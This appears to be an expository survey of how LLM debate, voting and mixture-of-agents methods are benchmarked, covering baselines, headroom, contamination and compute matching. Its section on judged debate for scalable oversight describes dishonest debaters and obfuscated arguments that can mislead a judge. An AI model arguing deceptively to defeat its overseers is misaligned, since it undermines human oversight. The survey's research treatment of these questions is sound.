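# Evaluating AI debate and other multi-model inference methods: benchmarks, baselines and equal-compute comparisons

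## Debate, voting and other ways to use several model calls

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text, called the prompt, and generates a continuation, called the completion. Each run is a call. Models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The model usually draws each new token at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can lead to different answers on different calls.

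A second call may therefore answer correctly when the first did not. Researchers have proposed many ways of combining calls on one question to improve on a single pass, meaning one call that produces one answer. Copies of a model can vote, or they can read one another's answers and revise their own. A further call can instead merge their drafts. Two models can also argue opposite sides before a judge, though this has a different purpose. All of these methods use more compute than a single pass, so a gain has to justify the extra compute, and it has to come from the feature that gives the method its name.

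Researchers measure gains with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, usually with known answers. Accuracy is the share of questions that a method answers correctly. Differences in accuracy are measured in percentage points, so a rise from 85% to 90% is a gain of five points, although it removes a third of the errors.

### A peer debate in nine calls

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced peer debate between language models. One of its examples gives three agents the question "What is 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26?" The answer is 160. An agent is one running instance of a model with its own conversation.

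1. In the first round each agent gets the question and answers alone. That takes three calls. The answers in the example were 236, −214 and 210, all wrong.
2. A script then copies each agent's solution, reasoning included, into the prompts of the other two, and asks every agent for an updated answer that uses the others' solutions as advice. After these three calls all three agents gave 160.
3. The third round repeats the second with the new replies, which brings the total to nine calls. If the agents still disagree at the end, the most common final answer wins.

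This procedure doesn't check answers against the truth, so agents can persuade one another to adopt a wrong answer as well as to correct one. Du and colleagues report debates that converged on a wrong value. Their arithmetic example is a favourable case because the debate produced 160, which no vote among 236, −214 and 210 could have done.

Papers differ on whether the agents' independent first answers count as a round of debate. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, count them as round one, so their three rounds contain two exchanges. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, count only the exchanges and treat a plain majority vote as a debate of zero rounds. With three agents, "three rounds" means nine calls under the first convention and twelve under the second.

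"Debate" also covers other designs. ICLR Blogposts' *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* tested five of them, including Multi-Persona, in which one agent proposes an answer, another is told to oppose it, and a third picks the solution. A result for one design may not hold for another.

### Voting, merging and reasoning at length

The same nine calls could instead be used for nine independent attempts at the question. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, called self-consistency, a year before peer debate. The prompt asks the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, which is known as chain-of-thought. A script then collects the completions, ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer.

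If four of nine attempts at the sum give 160 and the other five give five different wrong numbers, 160 wins with fewer than half the votes. The method assumes that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer while faulty ones tend to reach different answers. If most attempts share a mistake, such as adding before multiplying, the vote returns the wrong answer.

Early gains from voting were large. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, voting over forty samples from Google's PaLM-540B model reached 74.4% accuracy, against 56.5% for a single chain of reasoning that used the most likely token at each step. Voting requires answers that a script can match with one another, so it can't be used to choose among biographies of the same person, which will all be worded differently.

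Mixture-of-agents avoids that restriction by replacing the count with another model call. For the arithmetic question, eight calls could write drafts and a ninth could read them and write the final answer, which need not match any draft. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the models that write drafts proposers and the model that merges them the aggregator. The merging prompt includes a warning that some drafts may be biased or wrong. The paper's standard version has three layers. Six models write drafts, the same six each read all the drafts and write a new response, and one model writes the final text, for thirteen calls in all.

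That version scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. These scores are win rates adjusted for response length, not accuracies. For each of AlpacaEval's 805 open-ended instructions, an evaluator built on GPT-4 compares the response with one from a reference model. The scores therefore measure which text another model prefers, and don't show whether merging drafts would solve more arithmetic problems.

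An alternative that appears to need less compute is to let a single agent reason for longer. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between using compute in parallel and using it in sequence. Self-consistency uses it in parallel. Self-refinement, in which a model repeatedly revises its own answer, uses it in sequence, as does a long chain of reasoning. Peer debate does both, because agents answer in parallel within each round and revise their answers from one round to the next.

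Some models can make use of longer chains than others. In one experiment in *Think More or Read More?* (2026), a single chain from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, stopped improving on GSM8K at about 276 generated tokens, although the limit was 8,192. Its accuracy was 88.9%, against 93.7% for a debate, and self-consistency gave the same gain with no messages between agents. Developers have since trained reasoning models to make use of much longer chains. The tokens these models generate before the final answer are called thinking tokens. They increase the number of tokens that every other method uses. In a debate, for example, each agent now produces a long chain of its own. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested one such model, Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, and reports 85.0% for a single agent at 1,473 tokens per question and 90.0% for debate at 21,472, which is 14.6 times as many.

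### The first peer-debate experiment

Du and colleagues released their paper in May 2023 and published it at a machine-learning conference in 2024. Most of their tests used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, with three agents debating for two rounds. They compared debate with a single agent, with reflection (one agent that checks its own answer once) and with a majority vote. The vote used six samples to match the debate's six model calls.

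| Task | Questions | Single agent | Reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, % correct | 100 | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K, % correct | 100 | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| MMLU, % correct | 100 | 63.9 | 57.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Valid chess moves, % | 100 | 29.3 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 45.2 |
| Biographies, % of facts | 524 | 66.0 | 68.3 | none | 73.8 |
| Quality of chess moves, engine score | 300 | 91.4 | 102.1 | 105.2 | 122.9 |

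MMLU is a set of four-choice questions from academic subjects. The biographies were all of computer scientists, and ChatGPT itself judged whether each one agreed with a list of known facts. People checked 100 of those judgements and found 93 correct.

Debate came first on every task. It beat the single agent by 7 to 16 points on the five percentage measures, and the vote by 4 to 9 points on the four where a vote was possible. The lead over the vote is more informative, but it is uncertain with only 100 questions. On GSM8K it amounts to four questions, and the paper gives error margins of 3.9 points for the vote and 3.5 for debate. Debate also led on two further samples of GSM8K questions, by 5 and 8 points, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The ordering was the same with GPT-4, which scored 88% on MMLU with debate, 84% with the vote and 82% as a single agent.

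The size of debate's gain also depended on the strength of the vote it was compared with. In the first version of the paper, from May 2023, debate scored the same 81.8% on arithmetic, but the vote scored only 69.0%, and there was no vote on MMLU. The published version used a stronger vote, which cut debate's lead on arithmetic from 12.8 points to 6.8. Compute was also only approximately matched. On arithmetic, debate generated 548 tokens per question and the vote 564, but those counts exclude the prompts, and a debater's second-round prompt includes the other agents' solutions.

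These results are for models from 2023, when one call to GPT-3.5 got a third of the sums wrong. Choi and colleagues later found that voting alone accounts for most of the gain usually credited to debate.

### Debate before a judge

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) separates debate that improves a joint answer from debate for oversight. The second kind, judged debate, is the older idea. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* for AI systems whose work people could not check unaided. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

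The arithmetic question shows how debate is meant to help a judge who loses track of long sums. One debater argues for 160 and the other for 210. The first points out that 210 is only 14 × 15, and that the remaining terms, 8 + 20 − 78, come to −50. The judge then only has to check that −50 belongs in the total, rather than solve the whole problem.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel each, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images, even though the researchers counted an image as a win for the liar if any of the nine false digits succeeded.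 With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The honest debater's six-pixel win rate fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to one false digit in advance.

The useful measure here is the judge's accuracy with the debate, compared with the same judge's accuracy without it. The debaters' own accuracy would be meaningless as a score, because the experimenters assigned one debater the truth and the other a falsehood, so exactly half of their answers are right however the debate goes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) places such tests within scalable oversight, the effort to let a less capable evaluator supervise a more capable model. It also discusses the known problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater on the wrong side can build a case so long and complicated that the honest side has no short rebuttal. More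 skilled debaters could then leave the judge worse off. Many later experiments add a one-sided comparison called consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer before the judge.

Neither kind of result can replace the other. If peer debate raises accuracy from 85% to 90%, for example, that is not evidence that a person who cannot solve the problems would pick the right side of an argument about them.

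### Five choices in every evaluation

Testing one of these methods requires choosing questions, a baseline, a budget, a scoring rule and a statistical test. The experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, which compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine samples, shows how much the result depends on each choice.

They tested 23 open models, most of them small, on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and on 40 biographies. They chose small models because debate cannot improve the answers of a model that already gets everything right.

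How much debate appears to help depends on the baseline it is compared with. On GSM8K the debates averaged 91.2%, which is 3.3 points better than one agent but only 0.2 points better than the vote. A paper that reported only the comparison with one agent would make debate look much more effective.

Debate and the vote each used nine calls and generated nearly the same number of tokens. But debaters also processed one another's replies in each round, so debate used 3.4 times as many tokens including prompts and took 1.6 times as long. Matching total tokens instead of calls would have allowed the vote about thirty samples.

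Scoring can go wrong even on arithmetic questions. A debater may write that another agent found −214, explain the error and conclude with 160. A script that takes the first number it finds will record −214. Ferreira and colleagues therefore took the last answer stated in a multiple-choice response, and they marked a question wrong if no agent gave a readable answer.

Lastly, a difference may be due to luck. Both methods answered the same questions, so the researchers could compare them question by question and estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws new sets of questions at random from the original set, with repeats, and recalculates the difference for each. The middle 95% of the results form an interval, and if it includes zero, the data do not show which method is better. Ferreira and colleagues could not distinguish debate's 0.2-point lead on GSM8K from zero.

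## The question sets and how much room for improvement they leave

Debate can beat a vote only on questions that the vote gets wrong, so the choice of questions limits how much debate can improve on the vote. Early papers on peer debate rarely used the same questions. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, found that some tested mathematics while others tested translation or programming, and that one used a new question set that was not fully public. Researchers also overlooked each other's tests. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) presents CommonsenseQA as new to debate research, although Zhang and colleagues had run five debate methods on it seven months earlier.

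### From sums to olympiad problems

Du and colleagues generated the arithmetic questions in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* from a template rather than using a fixed set. They filled the template with six random whole numbers from 0 to 30 and checked the final integer. Later papers kept the task's name, but their questions may differ in difficulty. For example, the sample question in *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is "What is 23 + 47?"

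In a typical GSM8K problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, and the model has to find the total number of bolts. It explains its reasoning and ends with a single number, here 3, which a script compares with the known answer.

MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a script can grade each answer by reading off the chosen letter. Du and colleagues took questions from all the subjects. Choi and colleagues used only professional medicine and formal logic. Nguyen and colleagues used the same two subjects, with 272 and 126 questions respectively. A reported gain "on MMLU" can therefore refer to quite different sets of questions.

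CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as "Sammy wanted to go to where the people were. Where might he go?" The options include "populated areas" and "race track", and Nguyen and colleagues list "race track" as the correct answer. That may be a slip in their paper. If the error is in the answer key, a model that sensibly chooses "populated areas" is marked wrong, and debate should not improve its score on that question.

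The biographies need a looser scoring rule. Du and colleagues excluded from the score every known fact for which ChatGPT, as the judge, answered "uncertain". A biography can therefore leave out a fact without losing points, and the scoring misses invented claims that don't concern anything on the list of known facts.

As models improved, researchers moved to harder question sets. MMLU-Pro has more demanding questions than MMLU and more answer options, which makes lucky guesses rarer. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 85% with four options and 82% with ten.

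GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts wrote them, and people with doctorates in other fields find them difficult. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses all 448, and *When Order Matters* (2026) uses GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198. BIG-Bench Hard is a selection of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, which has over 200 tasks according to *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025). Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks are small logic puzzles with a short answer that a script can match.

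MuSiQue and FRAMES contain multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence. A four-hop question might ask which river runs through the birthplace of the architect of a city's tallest building. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) used FRAMES and the 1,175 four-hop questions from MuSiQue. Answers vary in wording, so another model used fixed rules to compare each one with the known answer.

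Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level academic questions, some with images. IMO-AnswerBench is a set of problems with short final answers, at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. *SVR-MAD* (Jiang, Shahout and colleagues, 2026) used both, but kept only the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam that need neither images nor mathematics.

*ARMOR-MAD* (2026), *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) and *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also each used several of these sets.

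| Benchmark | Studies that use it | Example of a single-pass score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Du and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues | 81.4%, Qwen2.5-7B in Choi and colleagues |
| GSM8K | the same three, Zhang and colleagues, *ARMOR-MAD*, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* | 93.6%, GPT-4o-mini in Zhang and colleagues |
| MMLU, all or part | all six above, Li and colleagues, *The Cost of Consensus* | 82.4%, GPT-4o-mini in Li and colleagues |
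| CommonsenseQA | Zhang and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* | 82.9%, GPT-4o-mini in Zhang and colleagues |
| Biographies | Du and colleagues | 66.0% of facts, GPT-3.5 in the same study |
| MMLU-Pro | Zhang and colleagues, Li and colleagues, *ARMOR-MAD*, *When Order Matters*, *Beyond Solo and Consistency* | 65.0%, Qwen2.5-14B in Li and colleagues |
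| GPQA, all or part | *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate*, Li and colleagues, *When Order Matters*, *Beyond Solo and Consistency* | 42.2%, Qwen2.5-14B in Li and colleagues |
| FRAMES | Tran and Kiela | 70.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same study |
| MuSiQue, four-hop | Tran and Kiela | 49.1%, Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the same study |
| Humanity's Last Exam, part | Jiang and colleagues | none; a vote scored 14.1% with DeepSeek-V3.1 |
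| IMO-AnswerBench, part | Jiang and colleagues | none; a vote scored 36.7% with GPT-OSS-120B |

The strongest models of late 2026 do much better than all of these. The scores show how much room for improvement the experiments had, but a current model would leave less.

The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. When asked directly for an answer, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% on MMLU in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 82.2% in Li and colleagues' tests. Asking the model to think step by step raised the lower score to 80.7%, so most of the gap probably comes from whether the model reasoned before it answered. Judged by the direct-answer scores alone, debate would appear to have about twice as much room for improvement in the first study as in the second.

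### Headroom

Headroom is the share of questions that the single model still gets wrong. If the model already scores 95%, no method can add more than 5 points, which is five questions on a 100-question test.

In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) argues that repeated sampling has become wasteful for this reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with a single chain of reasoning on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Three chains raised that to 99.2%, and fifteen raised it to 99.6% while using roughly fifteen times as many tokens as one. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, twenty chains raised the score of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by only 0.4 points, which is one question out of the 250 Loo used for that model.

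Loo tested only two models, both on questions that were easy for them. But the pattern also appears in other studies, including Wang, Wei and colleagues' original self-consistency experiment with PaLM-540B.

| Model and benchmark | Single chain, % | Several chains, % | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B, GSM8K | 56.5 | 74.4 | 17.9 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 73.9 | 87.3 | 13.4 | 51% |
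| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 87.1 | 94.0 | 6.9 | 53% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 93.6 | 95.7 | 2.1 | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MATH-500 | 98.0 | 99.6 | 1.6 | 80% |

The figures for Llama and Qwen come from Choi and colleagues, and those for GPT-4o-mini from Zhang and colleagues. The number of chains ranges from five to forty, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the gain in points shrinks steadily as single-chain accuracy rises, while the share of errors removed does not. Sampling removed about half the errors of both Llama and Qwen, but Qwen started with half as many. Sampling may therefore remove as large a share of a strong model's errors as of a weaker one's and still not be worth the extra compute on an easy benchmark.

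Loo also reports that Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly with more than fifteen chains, and attributes this to noise from the extra chains. But the final answer was chosen by another model call rather than by a vote, so the decline may reflect that model's difficulty with so many long solutions.

A low score doesn't guarantee that there is much to gain. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini left 27 points of room for improvement on MATH, a set of competition problems, but voting added only 1.1. On GSM8K, voting added 2.1 of a possible 6.4 points. The contrast was sharper for Qwen2.5-7B in tests by Choi and colleagues. Voting recovered 17.6 of the 18.6 points available on arithmetic, but only 0.9 of 52.3 on HH-RLHF, which tests agreement with human raters about which reply is better. Voting corrects errors that vary from sample to sample, as most arithmetic errors do.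 It can't correct a preference that differs from the raters', because the model will express that preference in every sample.

Missing knowledge also limits how much of the headroom a method can reach. On MuSiQue, Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with a chain of agents that each handled one step, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both were wrong on 714 of the 1,175 questions, and the correct answer appeared in the single agent's reasoning in only 3.4% of these cases. The 714 questions make up 61 points of nominal headroom, but a method that only recombines what the model already produces can reach very little of it.

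### Small models and hard questions

Researchers who want more errors to correct can use weaker models, as Ferreira and colleagues did, or harder questions. Nguyen and colleagues used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Choi and colleagues mainly used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and added a check at 32 billion.

Small open models are also cheap, and no company can withdraw them in the middle of a study. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* ran its main experiments partly on Grok 4.1 but had to switch to Grok 4.3 for several later ones because the older model was no longer supported.

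The drawback is that the results may not carry over to stronger models, or even to other small ones. Using four Qwen2.5-3B agents on GSM8K, Nguyen and colleagues measured 60.0% accuracy for debate and 74.9% for a vote. With Llama 3.1 8B, both methods scored 85.4%. Researchers who tested only the smaller model would have concluded that debate seriously harms accuracy.

Small models make more mistakes that another agent could correct, but they may also be worse at telling good corrections from bad ones. Li and colleagues tested a design in which one agent has to oppose the other. It scored 12.9 points below a direct answer with Qwen2.5-7B, but only 1.7 points below with Qwen2.5-14B. Experiments on small models can therefore overstate or understate how much debate would help larger ones.

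Harder questions allow tests with larger models. *ARMOR-MAD* uses MATH Level 5, the most difficult part of MATH, because agents often disagree on these questions at first. It adds GSM8K, where they mostly agree, to test whether its method avoids unnecessary debates. Both sets are chosen before any model answers, so other researchers can reuse the same questions.

Jiang and colleagues went further and selected questions based on the models' own answers. Their method, SVR-MAD, gives an answer more credit when an agent sticks to it after a challenge. They ran six agents per question and dropped every question on which all six agreed before the debate, whether the shared answer was right or wrong. That left 297 questions from IMO-AnswerBench for GPT-OSS-120B and 299 for DeepSeek-V3.1. For Humanity's Last Exam, it left 267 and 276, respectively.

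Excluding questions on which all the agents agree saves money, and SVR-MAD wouldn't change those answers because it only pairs agents that disagree. But excluding them makes gains look larger. On the 297 questions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 36.7% with a vote and 42.8% with SVR-MAD, a difference of about 18 questions. If the set had included another 100 questions on which the agents agreed, both methods would have scored the same on them, and the 18-question difference would be a gain of about 4.5 points instead of 6.1.

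The filter can also hide cases where debate makes answers worse. In an ordinary peer debate, agents reread one another's solutions even when they agree, and may abandon a correct answer. If the researchers have removed the questions on which all six were right at the start, the scores leave out any such losses on those questions. Jiang and colleagues also note that the scores cannot be compared between models, because the filter removes different questions for each model.

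### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, often with their answers, were in a model's training data. A model that has memorized an answer will give it on nearly every call, so voting or messages between models have little left to correct. This leaves less room for improvement on the benchmark, even though the model may reason no better than before.

Freshly generated sums largely avoid the problem. For published questions, *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* concludes that existing remedies either need expensive private question sets or fail to resolve it fully. *The Cost of Consensus* uses GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger, unusual ones. With a direct prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 91.1% on GSM8K in tests by Zhang and colleagues and 56.8% on GSM-Hard in tests by Li and colleagues. Calculations with large numbers are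 harder even for a model that has never seen the original problem, so this drop does not measure memorization.

Tran and Kiela changed the wording instead. They made two new versions of the four-hop MuSiQue questions:

- For the light version, a script swapped stock phrases, such as "founded" for "established".
- For the deep version, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each question completely, with instructions to preserve its meaning, its answer and its chain of steps.

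They then tested the single agent and the chain of agents with two models, at limits of 1,000 and 2,000 thinking tokens. In all four combinations of model and limit, light rewording lowered the single agent's score and deep rewording raised it. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.1% on the original questions, 32.6% on the light version and 35.8% on the deep one. With Qwen3-30B, it scored 26.0%, 24.9% and 26.8% on the same three versions. The chain of agents showed this pattern in only two of the four combinations. Many of the differences are small enough to be chance.

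Tran and Kiela suspect that the models had memorized or overfitted the original questions. Results on the light version fit that explanation, but results on the deep version do not fit it well, because that version removes far more of the original wording and a model that relied on memory should have done worse on it. A simpler explanation is that the rewriting made convoluted questions clearer. The rewriter was also one of the two models tested, and it gained between 1.4 and 2.7 points, while Qwen gained at most 0.8.

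The test is more informative about how the methods compare. The rewording did not change which method scored higher. The single agent outscored the chain of agents on every version, with both models and at both limits.

Contamination can also arise within a study when a method needs training. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* trains a small model to prune debates, using 98 training, 50 validation and 100 test questions from GPQA. That makes 248 questions, but the paper names GPQA Diamond as its source, which has only 198. Either some questions came from the larger GPQA set, or the validation questions overlap with the training or test questions. An overlap with the test questions would make the method look better than it is.

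### M3MAD-Bench, an attempt at a common test

Li and colleagues built M3MAD-Bench to compare debate methods on the same questions with the same models. It combines 13 existing datasets. Seven contain only text and cover general knowledge, mathematics, medicine and natural science. The other six include images and cover knowledge, mathematics, medicine and visual reasoning. The researchers drew 500 questions from each dataset, ran nine models ranging from one with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o-mini, and checked the final answers with a model trained for that purpose.

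They compared direct answers, step-by-step reasoning and a vote with three forms of debate. One is the peer debate of Du and colleagues. In another, one agent has to oppose the other. In the last, each agent must follow a different style of reasoning, such as writing a program. The average scores on the seven text datasets, in percent, were:

| Model | Direct answer | Vote | Peer debate | Assigned opponent | Assigned reasoning styles |
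|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 38.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 45.3 | 55.4 |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 57.1 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 60.1 | 64.9 |

Peer debate beat a direct answer with every model, by 1.0 to 2.9 points. Compared with the vote, it ranged from 0.2 points worse to 1.3 points better, and the tables give no margins of error. The two other debate designs always did worse than a direct answer, so the effect of debate depends on its design even when the questions and models stay the same.

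On the image datasets, assigned reasoning styles had the highest average with all five models tested, but the averages depend heavily on which datasets are included. Step-by-step reasoning did badly on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, which lowered the vote's score too. With InternVL3-8B, peer debate led the vote by an average of 4.5 points over the six datasets, but by 1.4 points when PathVQA is excluded.

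Li and colleagues conclude that debate helps more with reasoning than with factual recall. With Qwen2.5-14B, debate raised the score over a direct answer from 79.8% to 84.2% on MATH, but only from 76.4% to 77.4% on MMLU. This contrast nearly disappears when debate is compared with the vote, over which it gained 1.4 points on MATH and 1.2 on MMLU. It remains on VisualPuzzles, where InternVL3-14B scored 43.2% with the vote and 54.2% with debate.

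They also tried groups of three different models and found no large improvement over copies of one model. The baseline was demanding because it used the best single model for each dataset, which nobody could pick in advance. The mixed group still did better in peer debate on MATH and on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, but did worse on MMLU.

Finally, the researchers read 100 failed debates. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In 17, a correct answer came up but was not selected as the final one, so a better selection method might have got those questions right without more debate.

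M3MAD-Bench standardizes the questions and the models, but not the compute. The vote used five calls per question, peer debate used six, and the version with assigned reasoning styles used nine.

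## The baseline a method is compared with

Even with the questions and the model fixed, the verdict on debate depends on what researchers compare it with. The results in *Debate or Vote* support two opposite conclusions. Choi and colleagues ran seven benchmarks with each of two small models, which makes 14 pairs of model and benchmark. In the main form of debate, five agents answered and then revised their answers twice. Average accuracies, in percent, were:

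| Model | Single pass | Vote over five answers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0 | 76.9 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 |
| All 14 pairs | 67.0 | 74.7 | 71.5 |

Debate scores 4.5 points higher than a single pass but about 3 points lower than a vote among the five answers. A paper that left out the vote would recommend debate, even though the full data suggest taking the vote without any debate.

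Different baselines test different claims:

| Baseline | What a win over it shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | The whole method is more accurate than one call | Whether a better prompt or a few more samples would do as well |
| Well-prompted single pass | Better instructions for one call don't give the same gain | Whether more samples would |
| Vote over as many samples as there are agents | The method does more than collect several answers | Whether the calls used for later rounds would have helped a vote as much |
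| Vote over the debate's own first-round answers | The final answers are better than the ones the debate started from | Whether further independent samples would have improved them as much |
| Best member of a mixed roster | Combining the models beats one call to the best of them | Whether several calls to the best one would do better still |
| Vote of the same mixed roster | The exchange adds something to the mix of models | Whether a larger vote would add as much |

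### One call and its prompt

A single pass is the easiest baseline to beat, and how easy depends on its prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, gave GPT-3.5 the same questions with and without a worked example in the prompt. They used 100 questions from GSM8K, 100 from the commonsense set ECQA and 460 from FOLIO-wiki, a set of logic problems in which the model decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown. For FOLIO-wiki, the worked example labels every premise and cites the labels at each step of the reasoning. Averaged over the three sets, the accuracies in percent were:

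| Prompt | Single pass | Debate among three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Without a worked example | 67.4 | 71.7 |
| With a worked example | 75.6 | 73.9 |

The example raised the single pass's score by 8.2 points, about twice what debate added without the example. It raised the debaters' score by only 2.2 points. If researchers had given the example only to the debaters, debate would have appeared to gain 6.5 points, although it has no advantage when both methods get the example.

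In the second row, the single pass leads by two questions on each of the three sets, which is too few to mean much. Debate's lead in the first row comes mostly from GSM8K, where it answered nine more questions correctly. On FOLIO-wiki, smaller changes to the prompt reversed the order. Debate led by 75.7% to 73.3% when the prompt described the task, but the single pass led by 73.9% to 70.2% when the prompt also described the answer format.

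Zhang and colleagues object that Wang and colleagues tailored the single agent's prompts to the tasks, and that three datasets are too few. The objection about datasets is fair, but the one about prompts is weaker because the debaters received the same tailored prompts.

Their own study, *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, instead uses the generic instruction "Let's think step by step". The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1 on nine benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They compared five debate methods, adjusted to use about six calls per question. Two were the peer debate of Du and colleagues and Multi-Persona, which assigns an opponent. The others were Exchange-of-Thought, ChatEval and AgentVerse, which assign roles to the agents in various ways.

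With GPT-4o-mini, the five debate methods and nine benchmarks give 45 comparisons. By the averages in the results table, debate beat a direct answer in 32 of them (Zhang and colleagues count 34) but beat a single step-by-step answer in only 5. It beat a vote over step-by-step answers in 3 of 35 comparisons, because Zhang and colleagues did not run the vote on programming tasks. Across all four models, no debate method was significantly better than a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

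This comparison favours the baseline in one respect, because neither peer debate nor ChatEval asked its agents to reason step by step. That instruction alone had raised GPT-4o-mini's MMLU score by 15 points, so its absence may explain why peer debate scored 6 points below the step-by-step single pass on that benchmark. Both methods improved when Zhang and colleagues added the instruction. But the other three methods already included step-by-step reasoning, and they mostly scored below the baseline too.

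One of debate's clearest wins came from an unequal comparison. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, AgentVerse scored 85.6% with GPT-4o-mini, against 78.1% for a single pass with step-by-step reasoning. AgentVerse runs the programs its agents write and shows them the results, but the baseline could not run its program. A single model that could test and repair its own code would have been a fairer baseline.

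Zhang and colleagues also found that raising the number of agents from three to nine, or the number of rounds from two to four, usually made little difference. The exception was Exchange-of-Thought on GSM8K, which kept improving with more agents and eventually outperformed a single pass with step-by-step reasoning. To see where the losses came from, they compared each method's answers with direct answers, question by question. Multi-Persona, ChatEval and AgentVerse corrected many wrong answers but also replaced many correct ones. Peer debate and Exchange-of-Thought made fewer changes of either kind.

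### A vote over several answers

A baseline that takes a vote also benefits from having several answers. It usually uses one sample per agent, so a debate among five agents is compared with a vote over five samples. If debate does better, the gain did not come merely from sampling five answers. It may still have come from extra computation, because five agents that each revise twice make 15 calls, while the vote uses five.

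Choi and colleagues compare debate with a vote over the debaters' own first answers, which requires no extra calls because the debate already produces those answers. Both methods start from the same five answers, so any difference in their results must come from the revisions. The comparison can therefore show whether the ten later calls improved on the vote, but not whether ten more independent samples would have done just as well.

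The largest difference in Choi and colleagues' data was on arithmetic with Qwen, where a majority vote over the first answers scored 99% and debate scored 76%, lower than a single pass. Revision therefore turned the majority answer from right to wrong on at least 23% of the questions.

That one pair accounts for just over half of debate's total deficit. Without it, debate trails the vote by an average of 1.6 points instead of 3.1. Debate scored higher on 6 of the 14 pairs, the vote scored higher on 7, and they tied on one. With both models, debate was slightly ahead on formal logic and on HH-RLHF, the test of agreement with human raters. Debate never beat the vote by more than 2.7 points, but it lost on some pairs by a wide margin.

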